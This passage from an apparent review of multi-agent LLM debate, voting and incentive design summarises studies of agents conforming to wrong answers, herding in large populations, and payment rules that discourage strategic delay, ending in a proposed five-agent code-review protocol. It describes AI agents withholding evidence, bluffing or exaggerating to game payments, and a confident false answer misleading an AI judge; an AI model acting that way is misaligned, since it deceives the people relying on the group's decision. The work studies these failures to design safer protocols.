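| CommonsenseQA | 0 | 10 | −3.4 |
| MMLU | 3 | 7 | −3.4 |
| GSM8K | 6 | 4 | +0.3 |

The largest fall, from 40.0% to 28.0%, was on MMLU, in a team of one Llama and two Mistral agents. The scores of teams of only GPT-4o-mini, the strongest of the three models, changed by less than a percentage point on every task. Each figure comes from five samples of 100 questions, so small changes in a single team could be due to chance. On CommonsenseQA, scores fell for all ten teams, which is harder to attribute to chance, even though the teams shared models.

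Agents switched from right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and they were most likely to abandon a right answer when nobody else had given it. To see whether an incentive would stop this, the researchers told agents to maximise their points, with one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. The agents still abandoned right answers about as often, and in many cases more often.

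Agents gained nothing by agreeing in these debates, so the lost answers are better described as conformity than as strategic withholding. But an agent that defers because the others are probably right has no reason to stop when correct answers are rewarded, so the payoff test does not show whether agents reasoned this way or yielded blindly.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) reports a similar result for teams of five copies of one small model. It compares a vote on the agents' first answers with a debate in which every agent read all the others' previous answers. The table shows average accuracy over seven datasets.

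| Model | One agent | Vote, no debate | 2 rounds of debate | 3 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 71.1% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.9% | 67.6% |

Qwen's entire loss after two rounds of debate came from one dataset of arithmetic problems, on which its vote was right 99% of the time before debate and 76% after. On the other six datasets, voting averaged 73.2% and two rounds of debate averaged 73.4%. Llama's teams lost about 2.5 points on those six. The results are therefore better evidence that debate seldom beats voting for these models than that it usually does harm. Choi and colleagues report that voting also produced most of the gain for a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B.

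They explain the pattern with a model in which each agent keeps points for every possible answer. The probability that an agent gives an answer equals that answer's share of the agent's points. After each round, the agent adds one point for every answer it has seen, including its own.

Suppose three agents each start with 0.7 points for the right answer and 0.3 for the wrong one. Each is right 70% of the time, so on average 2.1 of their three answers are right. Each agent then adds one point for each answer, which gives it an average of 2.8 points out of 4 for the right answer, still 70%. This share is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value.

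Debate leaves each agent's expected accuracy unchanged in this model, but it makes the agents more alike because they have all added the same three points. A vote before the debate is right 78.4% of the time, but a vote after one round is right only 74.5% of the time. If the agents had started with ten points each instead of one, what they saw would have swayed them less, and the vote after one round would be right 78.0% of the time.

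In the model, right answers are no more persuasive than wrong ones. This assumption is reasonable when agents can only count verdicts, but less so when they can check each other's reasons. B can show A and C the exact character that gets past the filter, and the same check would expose a false claim of a flaw. Choi and colleagues found that giving correct answers more weight than misleading ones improved debates.

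The rule for reaching a final decision also affects accuracy. In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues varied only this rule while keeping the discussion the same. Under simple voting, each agent read a numbered list of everyone's final solutions and chose one. Voting worked better than consensus for reasoning tasks but worse for knowledge questions. Extra rounds of discussion before a vote lowered accuracy, as they did in Choi and colleagues' debates.

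### When each agent holds part of the evidence

In all these debates, every agent had the same question and material, so any agent could in principle have found the answer alone. Independent voting works best in that situation. It can fail completely when the evidence is divided among the agents, because a vote counts their conclusions without combining the facts behind them.

Alice and Bob's web page works only if exactly one of two modules converts special characters. It is an extreme case, because voters who have each read only one module could do no better than guess, however many of them voted. Li and colleagues' hidden-profile tasks are less extreme, and groups did far better on them once agents had to disclose everything they knew.

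*Beyond Frameworks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared protocols in such a setting. Five GPT-4o agents each received a different part of a hospital patient's record, such as test results or medications. Together they had to predict whether the patient had died, gone home, gone home with care services or moved to extended care. The discussion ended when the agents agreed, and if they hadn't agreed after a maximum number of rounds, they voted. Agents kept track of the discussion using either the full text of the last round or summaries they had written.

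| Protocol | Accuracy with full text | Accuracy with summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 50.7% | 46.2% |
| Sequential, fixed order | 57.8% | 59.8% |
| Sequential, random order | 45.2% | 46.7% |

A vote without discussion was right 47.2% of the time, so the fixed order looks like a clear success. It remained well ahead when a coordinating agent ran the discussion, with 58.8% accuracy against 46.2% for simultaneous turns. With full text, agents in a fixed order also read about a quarter as much as agents in simultaneous rounds, because they agreed after 1.3 rounds on average instead of 3.3.

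Speaking in sequence cannot explain this success, because a random sequence did 12 to 13 points worse. Compared with simultaneous turns, the random sequence was 5.5 points worse with full text and 0.5 points better with summaries. The success seems to depend on which agent speaks when. The agent with the summary of the patient's hospital stay was right 60.8% of the time by itself, while the other four scored between 33.7% and 41.2%. If that agent opened the fixed-order discussions and the others deferred to it, the team would agree quickly and score close to 60%, as it did.

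No protocol in the table beat that best-informed agent working alone, and neither did an agent with the entire record, which scored 57.8%. The rest of the record seems to have distracted more than it helped, so the best-informed agent probably already had the clues that mattered. The task is therefore a better test of whether a group defers to the right member than of how well it combines evidence.

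Wang and colleagues' second task, checking factual claims, shows more clearly why votes can fail. Each agent received one sentence of evidence, and only a few of the sentences were relevant to the claim. Agents with a relevant sentence were right 88.7% of the time, and those with an irrelevant one 19.2%. An agent with all the sentences was right 90.5% of the time. In a closed vote, the many agents with irrelevant sentences would outvote the few with relevant ones. The group needs a way for those few to speak and for the rest to recognise that their evidence is better.

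### Herding in large populations

A team of three or five is too small for a long herd to form. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied populations of 720 or 1,440 agents that acted one after another. Each agent read the titles of 48 newly generated songs, opened the lyrics of four and recommended as many of those four as it liked. The researchers varied the agents' tastes by giving them different ages, countries and favourite kinds of music in the prompts.

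Hashemi and colleagues ran 17 populations for each of 13 models, with 168,480 agents in all. In one population per model, agents chose without any information about the others. In eight, they saw how many recommendations each song had received so far. In the other eight, they also saw the songs sorted from most to least recommended.

The separate populations are like reruns of history from the same starting point. They should all end with roughly the same favourites if the songs' own appeal decides what becomes popular, and with different favourites if early choices decide it.

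Hashemi and colleagues' two main measures were divergence and unpredictability. Divergence compares recommendations in a population that saw the totals with those in the population that did not. It is the sum over all songs of p log(p/q), where p is a song's share of recommendations with totals visible and q is its share without. If there were only two songs and independent agents split evenly between them, a 90% to 10% split among agents who saw the totals would give a divergence of 0.37. Unpredictability is the average difference in a song's share between two populations that ran under identical conditions.

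Displaying the totals increased both measures in all 13 models. Hashemi and colleagues compared the results with Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs with or without seeing how often others had downloaded them.

| | Totals shown | Totals shown and songs sorted |
|---|---|---|
| AI models' average divergence, relative to people's | about 9 times | about 4 times |
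| Divergence of non-reasoning models, relative to reasoning models | 2.4 times | 3.2 times |
| Models in which the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' appeal did | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |

Among people, the first 30 choices were the better predictor only when the songs were sorted. Populations of AI agents that saw no totals were almost perfectly predictable, so the variation came from the feedback rather than from erratic individual choices.

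People also recovered from a bad start more reliably than the AI populations did. In 15 of the 16 human groups that saw totals, choices matched the songs' independent appeal more closely in the second half of the experiment than in the first. With unsorted songs, the average correlation with appeal rose from 0.63 to 0.77. Some AI populations moved closer to the songs' appeal and others moved further away, and with sorted songs their average change was close to zero. They might still have recovered in longer runs.

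More capable models herded less. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between a general index of capability and divergence was −0.85 with sorted songs and −0.55 with unsorted ones, the latter just short of statistical significance. With sorted songs, GPT-5 diverged about as much as people did, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model, diverged more than eight times as much. If the trend continues, newer models should herd less on simple choices like these. However, less herding did not guarantee self-correction, even in capable models.

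Divergence measures how far a population moved from what the same model's agents would have recommended independently. It does not measure lost accuracy, because no song is the correct one to recommend. The comparison with people is also loose, because people listened to and downloaded music, while the agents read lyrics and made recommendations.

Some of the effect comes from what agents look at rather than from changed opinions. Agents could recommend only songs they had opened, and they could open only four. When Hashemi and colleagues let them open twelve, divergence and unpredictability fell, although the main patterns remained. Code reviewers could influence one another in the same way. If the first few comments all concern one file, later reviewers may open that file and never look at the input filter, even if they haven't adopted anyone's opinion about whether the code is safe.

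None of the agents was rewarded for agreeing or for being right, and none could choose when to act. The herds therefore formed without strategic delay, as they do in the cascade models.

### People who answer with and without seeing others

Forecasts of company earnings allow a better test of accuracy, because the company later announces the true figure. Da and Huang (2020), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied Estimize, a website where people publish such forecasts and could originally read other users' forecasts before making their own. Users who read more of them gave less weight to what they knew themselves. Their own forecasts became more accurate, but the group's average became less so.

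People who look at others' forecasts may differ from those who do not, so Da and Huang also ran experiments with Estimize. They hid other forecasts for randomly chosen stocks and users, and the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of forecasts made with others visible. Estimize then switched to blind forecasting.

Frey and van de Rijt (2021) found the same contrast between individual and group accuracy in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*. People took turns answering questions with two options. Individuals were more accurate when they could see how many others had chosen each option, but the majority was wrong more often. Larger groups did better than smaller ones when the counts were hidden, but this advantage largely disappeared when the counts were visible.

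In the cascade model, reading earlier answers can make an individual agent more accurate while making the group's majority less accurate. If every signal is right 70% of the time, the third agent in a sequence raises its own accuracy to 78.4% by using the first two answers, yet the majority of a larger group is less accurate than it would be in a simultaneous vote. A developer who checked only whether each agent improved after reading the others could therefore choose the worse protocol.

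Frey and van de Rijt contrast their result with experiments in which people voted independently and then revised, where seeing others' votes tended to help. A simultaneous debate has the same structure, yet most teams in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* became less accurate when they revised. An independent first round preserves the agents' information, but they can still lose it in the second round if the final vote ignores their first answers.

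### Debate before a judge

In 38.4% of the designs that Motger and colleagues reviewed, the final decision is made by a single judge instead of by a vote among the debaters. Debaters then have to persuade a judge who may not be able to check their claims, and the last turn becomes more valuable.

Suppose A argues that the code is safe, B argues that it is not, and the judge has not read the code. If A speaks last, it can claim that another function removes the dangerous character before it reaches the database. B could refute a false claim by quoting the code, but it has no turn left. If B speaks last, it can answer the claim, so A gains little by making it. Speaking last therefore helps most with claims that an opponent can easily refute but a judge cannot easily check.

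It also creates a reason for strategic delay. The opponent has time to expose a false claim made in the first round, so a debater rewarded for winning should save such a claim for its final turn. A true but surprising argument may also be worth saving, since the opponent then has no time to prepare an answer.

When turns are simultaneous, both debaters submit their last statements without seeing each other's. This treats them equally, since neither has the last word, but each can still gain by saving an argument for the final statement, when the other cannot answer it. The judge may then have to choose between two untested final statements.

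Unanswered claims can mislead an AI judge. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* describes an experiment by Agarwal and Khanna in which one agent calmly gave a true answer and another gave a false one with confidence and emotion. After a single round of debate, the judge often chose the false answer. A judge may also give an argument more weight just because it comes last, if the position effect in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* extends from debaters to judges.

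Knowing that a turn is the last can change what an agent says. In Bandaru and colleagues' political debates, neutral agents moved 43% of the way back from their average position during the debate to their opening one when asked for a closing statement, and 31% when the same turn was presented as an ordinary round. The request for a closing statement also included instructions to sum up their arguments and reflect on any change of mind, so the wording may explain some of the difference.

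To isolate the last-word advantage, an experimenter would need to compare simultaneous and alternating turns with the same debaters, questions and judge. The side with the right answer should speak last in half of the alternating debates. The difference in the judge's accuracy between those debates and the other half would measure the advantage.

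## Rules that reduce the gain from waiting

An agent gains from answering late because it knows what the others said, and they may have no chance to reply. A designer can reduce that gain by hiding answers, making the ending unpredictable or changing the payments.

### Sealed first answers

The simplest rule requires every agent to answer before it can read the others' answers. The program puts the question to each agent separately, stores the replies, and releases them for discussion only when the last one has arrived.

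A program that runs all the agents can hide their answers from each other by leaving them out of the prompts. Agents with different owners may not trust whoever collects the answers, so they can use a commit-reveal scheme, in which each agent first posts a scrambled version of its answer and later unlocks it. The extra step takes time, and *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) left it out of its forecasting experiments to make large-scale testing practical.

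Sealing prevents copying in the first round, so no information cascade can start there. Da and Huang's blind earnings forecasts support the rule, at least for people. But sealing cannot make errors independent, so nine sealed answers from Kohli's judges would still be worth only about two independent votes.

The designer must also decide which answer counts. If only the last one does, an agent loses nothing by making its sealed answer vague, as with an early bid in an auction with a hard close. If only the sealed answer counts, discussion cannot help the group. One solution is to reward agents for their sealed answers and use a later vote to decide the outcome.

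In the earlier example, the agents that are right split a prize. If sealed verdicts decide who wins and only B has said "unsafe", B has already won the whole prize and loses nothing by explaining the flaw. If the final ballot decided who wins, B would again do better by keeping quiet.

Under the first scheme, B also gains nothing by explaining its judgment, so the program should require B to give its evidence or add a team reward for a correct decision. B might also withhold a discovery that would help it against the same rivals on a later question.

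The later ballot should determine the outcome when agents hold different evidence. When they all have the same evidence, the sealed vote is a sensible default, since debate seldom did better in Choi and colleagues' tests. The main drawback of sealing is that agents duplicate work, because they can't build on each other's findings in the first round.

### Uncertain endings

After the first round, an agent can still withhold evidence until the end if it knows when that will be. Under a random ending, the program may stop after any report, with a probability it has announced in advance. The forecast or vote at that point becomes the result.

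In the two-bit example, Alice gains 0.31 bits by reporting at once and 0.50 by waiting for Bob. Waiting is therefore better only if her chance of reporting again exceeds 0.31/0.50, or about 62%. The market has to stay open through two draws before her second turn, one after her first report and one after Bob's. If each draw ends the market 22% of the time, her chance of another turn is 0.78 × 0.78 = 61%, so she should report at once.

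For an agent that cares only about its average payment, a 22% chance of the market ending is equivalent to a 22% cut in payments at each step. But while everyone still reports when payments shrink, a random ending means that in 22% of markets Bob never gets his turn and the forecast lacks his bit.

Neither method stops Alice from bluffing in this example, because 61% of the unlimited payment for a successful bluff is still unlimited.

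Auctioneers used random endings centuries ago, when bidding continued until a candle went out. Füllbrunn and Sadrieh (2006), in *Sudden Termination Auctions*, tested a modern version with 216 students. In each auction, three students bid for an item with a different private value for each of them, and the winner paid the second-highest bid. Some auctions lasted exactly six rounds. In the candle version, the auction had a 5% chance of ending after the first round, 10% after the second and so on, for an average of 5.3 rounds.

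When the auction had a fixed ending, the median bid of experienced bidders was below 20% of their value in the first round and below 40% in the fifth, then jumped to almost 100% in the sixth. In the candle auctions, the median first-round bid rose to 100% of value as bidders gained experience. In a third version, which ended after round five or six with equal probability, the jump came in round five, as soon as the auction could end.

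The ending rule had no significant effect on the seller's revenue or on how often the item went to the person who valued it most. A 5% risk was enough to change bidding because a bidder gives up little by entering their full value early in such an auction. Alice gives up 0.19 bits by reporting early, so it would take a greater risk to make her do so.

In a second experiment, Füllbrunn (2009), in *A comparison of Candle Auctions and Hard Close Auctions with Common Values*, had four people bid for an item that was worth the same unknown amount to all of them. Each had a private estimate of that amount, so they could learn from each other's bids. A bid counted as informative if it was high enough to give the person with the lowest estimate new information. Almost 60% of first-round bids were informative in the candle auctions, compared with 23% in auctions with a fixed ending.

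In the candle auctions, the visible price had nearly reached the item's true value by the last round, but under the fixed ending it was still close to the lowest estimate anyone could have received. This is good evidence that a random ending brings out information earlier, at least among people.

The bidders did not benefit from this openness. In the candle auctions, 71% of winners earned less than theory predicts for a sealed auction, compared with 56% under the fixed ending. People who bid over a longer period might learn to reveal less.

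### Payments that shrink with time

Chen and colleagues propose a discounted market scoring rule in a 2010 paper that incorporates earlier work by Dimitrov and Sami. Agents still revise the shared forecast, but the program multiplies the gain or loss on the i-th revision by δ^(i−1), where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ at 0.78, Alice's gain or loss on her second turn is 61% of the full amount, so she no longer gains by staying silent.

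For two agents with unconditionally independent signals, Chen and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium the forecast approaches the one the pooled signals justify, and that the expected gap shrinks exponentially. The two-bit example illustrates the proof. The two signals are worth 0.81 bits of payment together and 0.31 each alone. Each agent can secure at least 0.31 by reporting honestly once, so their combined expected payment must be at least 0.62.

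Now suppose payments halve after each of Bob's turns. If D bits of uncertainty remain after his first turn, the agents can earn at most D/2 later, so they must already have earned at least 0.62 − D/2. They have earned 0.81 − D by then, so D is at most 0.38. Repeating the argument shows that at most about 0.02 bits remain after ten turns. If payments fall by only 10% each time, the argument guarantees only that the uncertainty left after ten turns is at most just under 0.5 bits.

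The theorem covers only two agents that take turns, and it allows some bluffing. Steep discounts also give agents little reason to keep looking for a flaw. If payments halve each round, an agent that first finds the flaw in round five earns one-sixteenth of what it would have earned in round one. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Axelrod and others in which a form of discounting led people to trade earlier in a pooled betting market.

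### Payments that make honesty best at every turn

*Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (Ban, 2018) objects that this discount reduces bluffing but doesn't prevent it. Chen and colleagues apply one weight to both the new forecast and the one it replaces, while Ban gives each forecast its own weight, based on when the agent made that forecast. Under squared-error scoring, an agent receives the old forecast's error times its weight, minus the agent's own forecast's error times a smaller weight.

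In the two-bit example, suppose the starting forecast and Alice's first report each have a weight of 1 and Bob's report has a weight of w. Alice's expected gain is 0.0625 if she reports honestly and 0.125w if she stays silent, so honesty is better when w is below one-half. The same threshold rules out bluffing, because squared error cannot exceed 1, which limits the gain from a bluff.

Chen and colleagues' discount would also work here if it used squared errors and more than halved the payment for Alice's second turn. In this example, the scoring rule matters more than which of the two discounts is used.

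Without a discount, however, squared-error scoring can encourage withholding. Ban proves that when signals have normally distributed errors, such scoring never makes honesty the best policy for an agent that reports both before and after another. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* argues that the Brier score, which is based on squared errors, separates accuracy from strategic behavior, and this is true for an agent that reports once.

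The logarithmic rule is better at discouraging delay. If two such agents are equally accurate and start without shared information, early honesty is best whenever the correlation between their errors is −0.5 or higher. If Alice's typical error is half of Bob's, early honesty is best only for correlations up to 0.5. Ban proves that a steep enough discount makes early honesty best again under both scoring rules, unless the signals are perfectly correlated.

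Ban also considers two simpler payment rules:

| Payment rule | Honest | All signals revealed | Early | Limited subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary market scoring rule | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Everyone receives the final forecast's score | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Each agent receives the lowest score from any of its turns | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Ban's discount | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second rule is a team reward, which even an agent that knows nothing can collect. It also gives agents no reason to report early. Ending the market at a random time would give them one, because each agent would want its evidence in the forecast before the market stopped. The third rule makes a second report unprofitable, so an agent never shares what it learns after its first report.

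A smaller flaw in Ban's discount is that it rewards repetition. If the weight falls from 1 to 0.5, an agent that merely repeats a 50% forecast receives 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125. Subtracting this amount would restore Chen and colleagues' rule.

In *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, Ghoneim and Williamson (2012) try to design payments that make honesty an agent's best strategy even if others are dishonest. Each agent submits a public forecast and a private estimate based only on its own reasoning. The program pays an agent only for its last public forecast, which is compared with another agent's private estimate. The program uses whichever available estimate gives the agent the highest expected payment, assuming the agent's forecast is correct.

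An agent therefore gains nothing by waiting for a bad forecast to correct, because it already gets the most favourable comparison. Misleading the others does not help either, because their private estimates do not depend on what the agent said.

The sponsor must pay a larger subsidy, because one agent's gain no longer cancels another's loss. With squared errors and a starting forecast of 50%, an ordinary market scoring rule can cost the sponsor at most 0.25. With five agents, Ghoneim and Williamson's formula gives a worst case of 5. Under the logarithmic rule, the sponsor's possible loss is unlimited, because an agent could privately assign zero probability to something that then happens.

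The rule also relies on agents reporting their private estimates honestly, although an agent's own estimate does not affect its payment. Sealed first answers would solve part of this problem because the program would collect the estimates before any agent could be influenced.

The final version of Ghoneim and Williamson's rule pays an agent for its forecast or its private estimate, whichever scores higher once the answer is known. An agent can game this rule, although they present it as fully strategy-proof. Suppose everyone else's private estimate is 50%. An agent that knows nothing earns zero if it files 50% for both. If it instead files 100% as its forecast and 0% as its estimate, one of the two must be right, so it always earns 0.25. Paying for one of the two at random would prevent this.

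### Questions with no later answer

All these payments require someone to learn the truth eventually, which often doesn't happen, for example when a panel judges whether a policy caused an effect. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) uses a late forecast in place of the true answer.

Each agent reports once and sees all the earlier forecasts. After every report, the market ends with a fixed probability. The last forecast, r, becomes the reference, and an agent that moved the forecast from p to q receives

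r log₂(q/p) + (1 − r) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The last few agents receive a flat fee, because too little new evidence separates them from the reference.

An honest agent can expect the reference to match its own belief on average. In the two-readings example, the second reading moves a forecast of 80% to 94% with probability 0.68 and to 50% with probability 0.32, which averages to 80%.

But an agent can also influence the reference. Suppose the forecast stands at 50%, and B has a weak hint that makes "unsafe" 55% likely. B could claim to have strong evidence and report 90%. Later agents believe the claim and add their own independent readings, each 80% accurate. B would expect 0.01 bits from an honest report and the following from exaggeration:

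| Later readings reflected in the reference | B's expected payment for exaggerating, in bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.11 |
| 3 | −0.05 |

With three later readings, the truth outweighs B's claim often enough that B loses on average by exaggerating. Srinivasan and colleagues prove in general that honesty is an equilibrium if enough later agents have informative, conditionally independent signals.

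Copies of one model may not meet that condition. If three later agents make exactly the same errors, they add one reading instead of three, and exaggerating earns B 0.34 bits. If agents' errors have a correlation of 0.39, the formula for the equivalent number of independent votes gives at most 1/0.39, or about 2.6, however many agents are added. The formula is only a rough guide for forecasts, but adding copies clearly can't replace independent evidence.

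Begin and colleagues found that when ten agents, mostly built on one small Llama model, traded in a market, they were all right or all wrong far more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. Scoring agents against a reference from such a group could reward them for sharing a mistake and penalise one that corrected it.

Agents can also profit from conformity. If the first agent moves the forecast from 50% to 99% and everyone else goes along, it earns 0.92 bits whether or not the claim is true. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest placing any trusted agents at the end. For the code panel, the last reports could come from different models that can run the program.

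The method also needs many agents. If three of five receive the flat fee, the market rewards only two for their forecasts. Srinivasan and colleagues call for experiments to test their design.

Settling an ordinary market at its own final price is even riskier. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) compares such a market to a bubble, since nothing ties the price to the truth. It describes a market on whether scientific studies would replicate, which organisers settled this way after long delays. The forecasts were 75% accurate, but the traders had expected real results to determine their payments, so their accuracy does not show that the method works.

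### Whether payments move AI agents

These proofs assume that agents try to maximise their payments, but AI agents respond to stated payments inconsistently. GPT-4o bid later when Shah and colleagues gave the auction a fixed closing time, but Galanis's traders were no more secretive when secrecy could earn them money. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, agents still abandoned correct answers when they were offered points for giving them.

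The goal in an agent's prompt can change how it behaves. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) had GPT-5.1 act as an expert seller and set pairs of prices. In one type of market, sellers told to be self-interested charged 5 and 7 on average, and those told to value efficiency charged 2 and 6. Contrary to theory, customers could expect to lose money under every goal.

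The way a prompt describes an agent can also affect its behaviour more than the reward does. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) ran markets with ten GPT-5.2 traders, whose prompts told them to maximise their final wealth. In pilot runs, traders described as having a low tolerance for risk rarely took part and put most or all of their money elsewhere. A subsidy would therefore draw out little of what such agents know.

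Payments can help even when they don't motivate anyone. In Begin and colleagues' study, traders set their stakes with a fixed formula based on their confidence, the price and their wealth. Traders that had been right before had more money, so they moved the price further. The payments therefore recorded each trader's accuracy, and a program could also use such a record to weight votes.

Training, by contrast, changes agents' behavior according to the reward. Jha and colleagues' agents learned to withhold numbers when they were rewarded only for individual success. The payment rules above therefore matter most for agents that developers train on individual scores.

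For other agents, controlling what they see is more dependable because it does not depend on their motives. An agent cannot copy an answer that is missing from its prompt or withhold a document that the program has already sent to everyone. When Li and colleagues made disclosure compulsory, accuracy improved greatly without any payment. Mansuri and colleagues published private answers, which prevents agents from hiding dissent, though most of their models had little dissent to hide.

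### A protocol for five agents

These findings suggest a procedure for the code review, now with agents A to E:

1. The program sends the code to each agent separately. Each returns a sealed verdict, a probability that the code is unsafe and its evidence, including the relevant lines.
2. Once all five have replied, the program publishes all the evidence in random order, without names, verdicts or vote totals.
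3. Each agent checks the others' evidence, by running the code where possible, and reports any fact that could overturn the answer it favours. The program publishes these reports together.
4. Each agent casts a final private ballot. Nobody sees another ballot before voting, and no discussion follows.
5. The final majority decides. If it differs from the sealed majority, a person examines the evidence before the code is released.

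Suppose B's sealed estimate of the probability that the code is unsafe is 95%, and the other four agents say 20%. In a sealed vote, the agents would release the code by four to one. The program then publishes the character that gets past the filter. A, C and D test it, see another customer's orders and change their verdicts, but E does not. The final ballot is four to one for "unsafe", and the reversal prompts a human check.

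Developers who train the agents on their results can score the sealed probabilities by squared error and add a team reward for a correct final decision. Once a later audit confirms the flaw, B's squared error is 0.0025 and each other agent's is 0.64. Explaining the flaw does not change B's individual score, and it helps B earn the team reward.

Researchers have tested some parts of this procedure more directly than others:

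| Part | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Sealed first answers | Da and Huang tested them with people. AI debates often begin this way. |
| Compulsory disclosure | Li and colleagues tested it on tasks with divided evidence and found large gains for two models. |
| Hidden vote totals | Hashemi and colleagues found less herding among AI agents without totals, but their task had no correct answer. |
| Asking for facts against the leading answer | Li and colleagues found large gains when they combined this with a request for relevant facts. |
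| Final private ballot | Mansuri and colleagues collected private answers during discussions, which is only indirect evidence for a final ballot. |
| Payment for sealed answers plus a team reward | Theory supports the payment for sealed answers. Jha and colleagues tested a team reward alone. |

None of these studies tested the whole combination. A trial should compare it with a sealed vote alone, using the same agents and questions. The full protocol needs at least fifteen model calls instead of five, so the trial should also include a sealed vote of fifteen agents.
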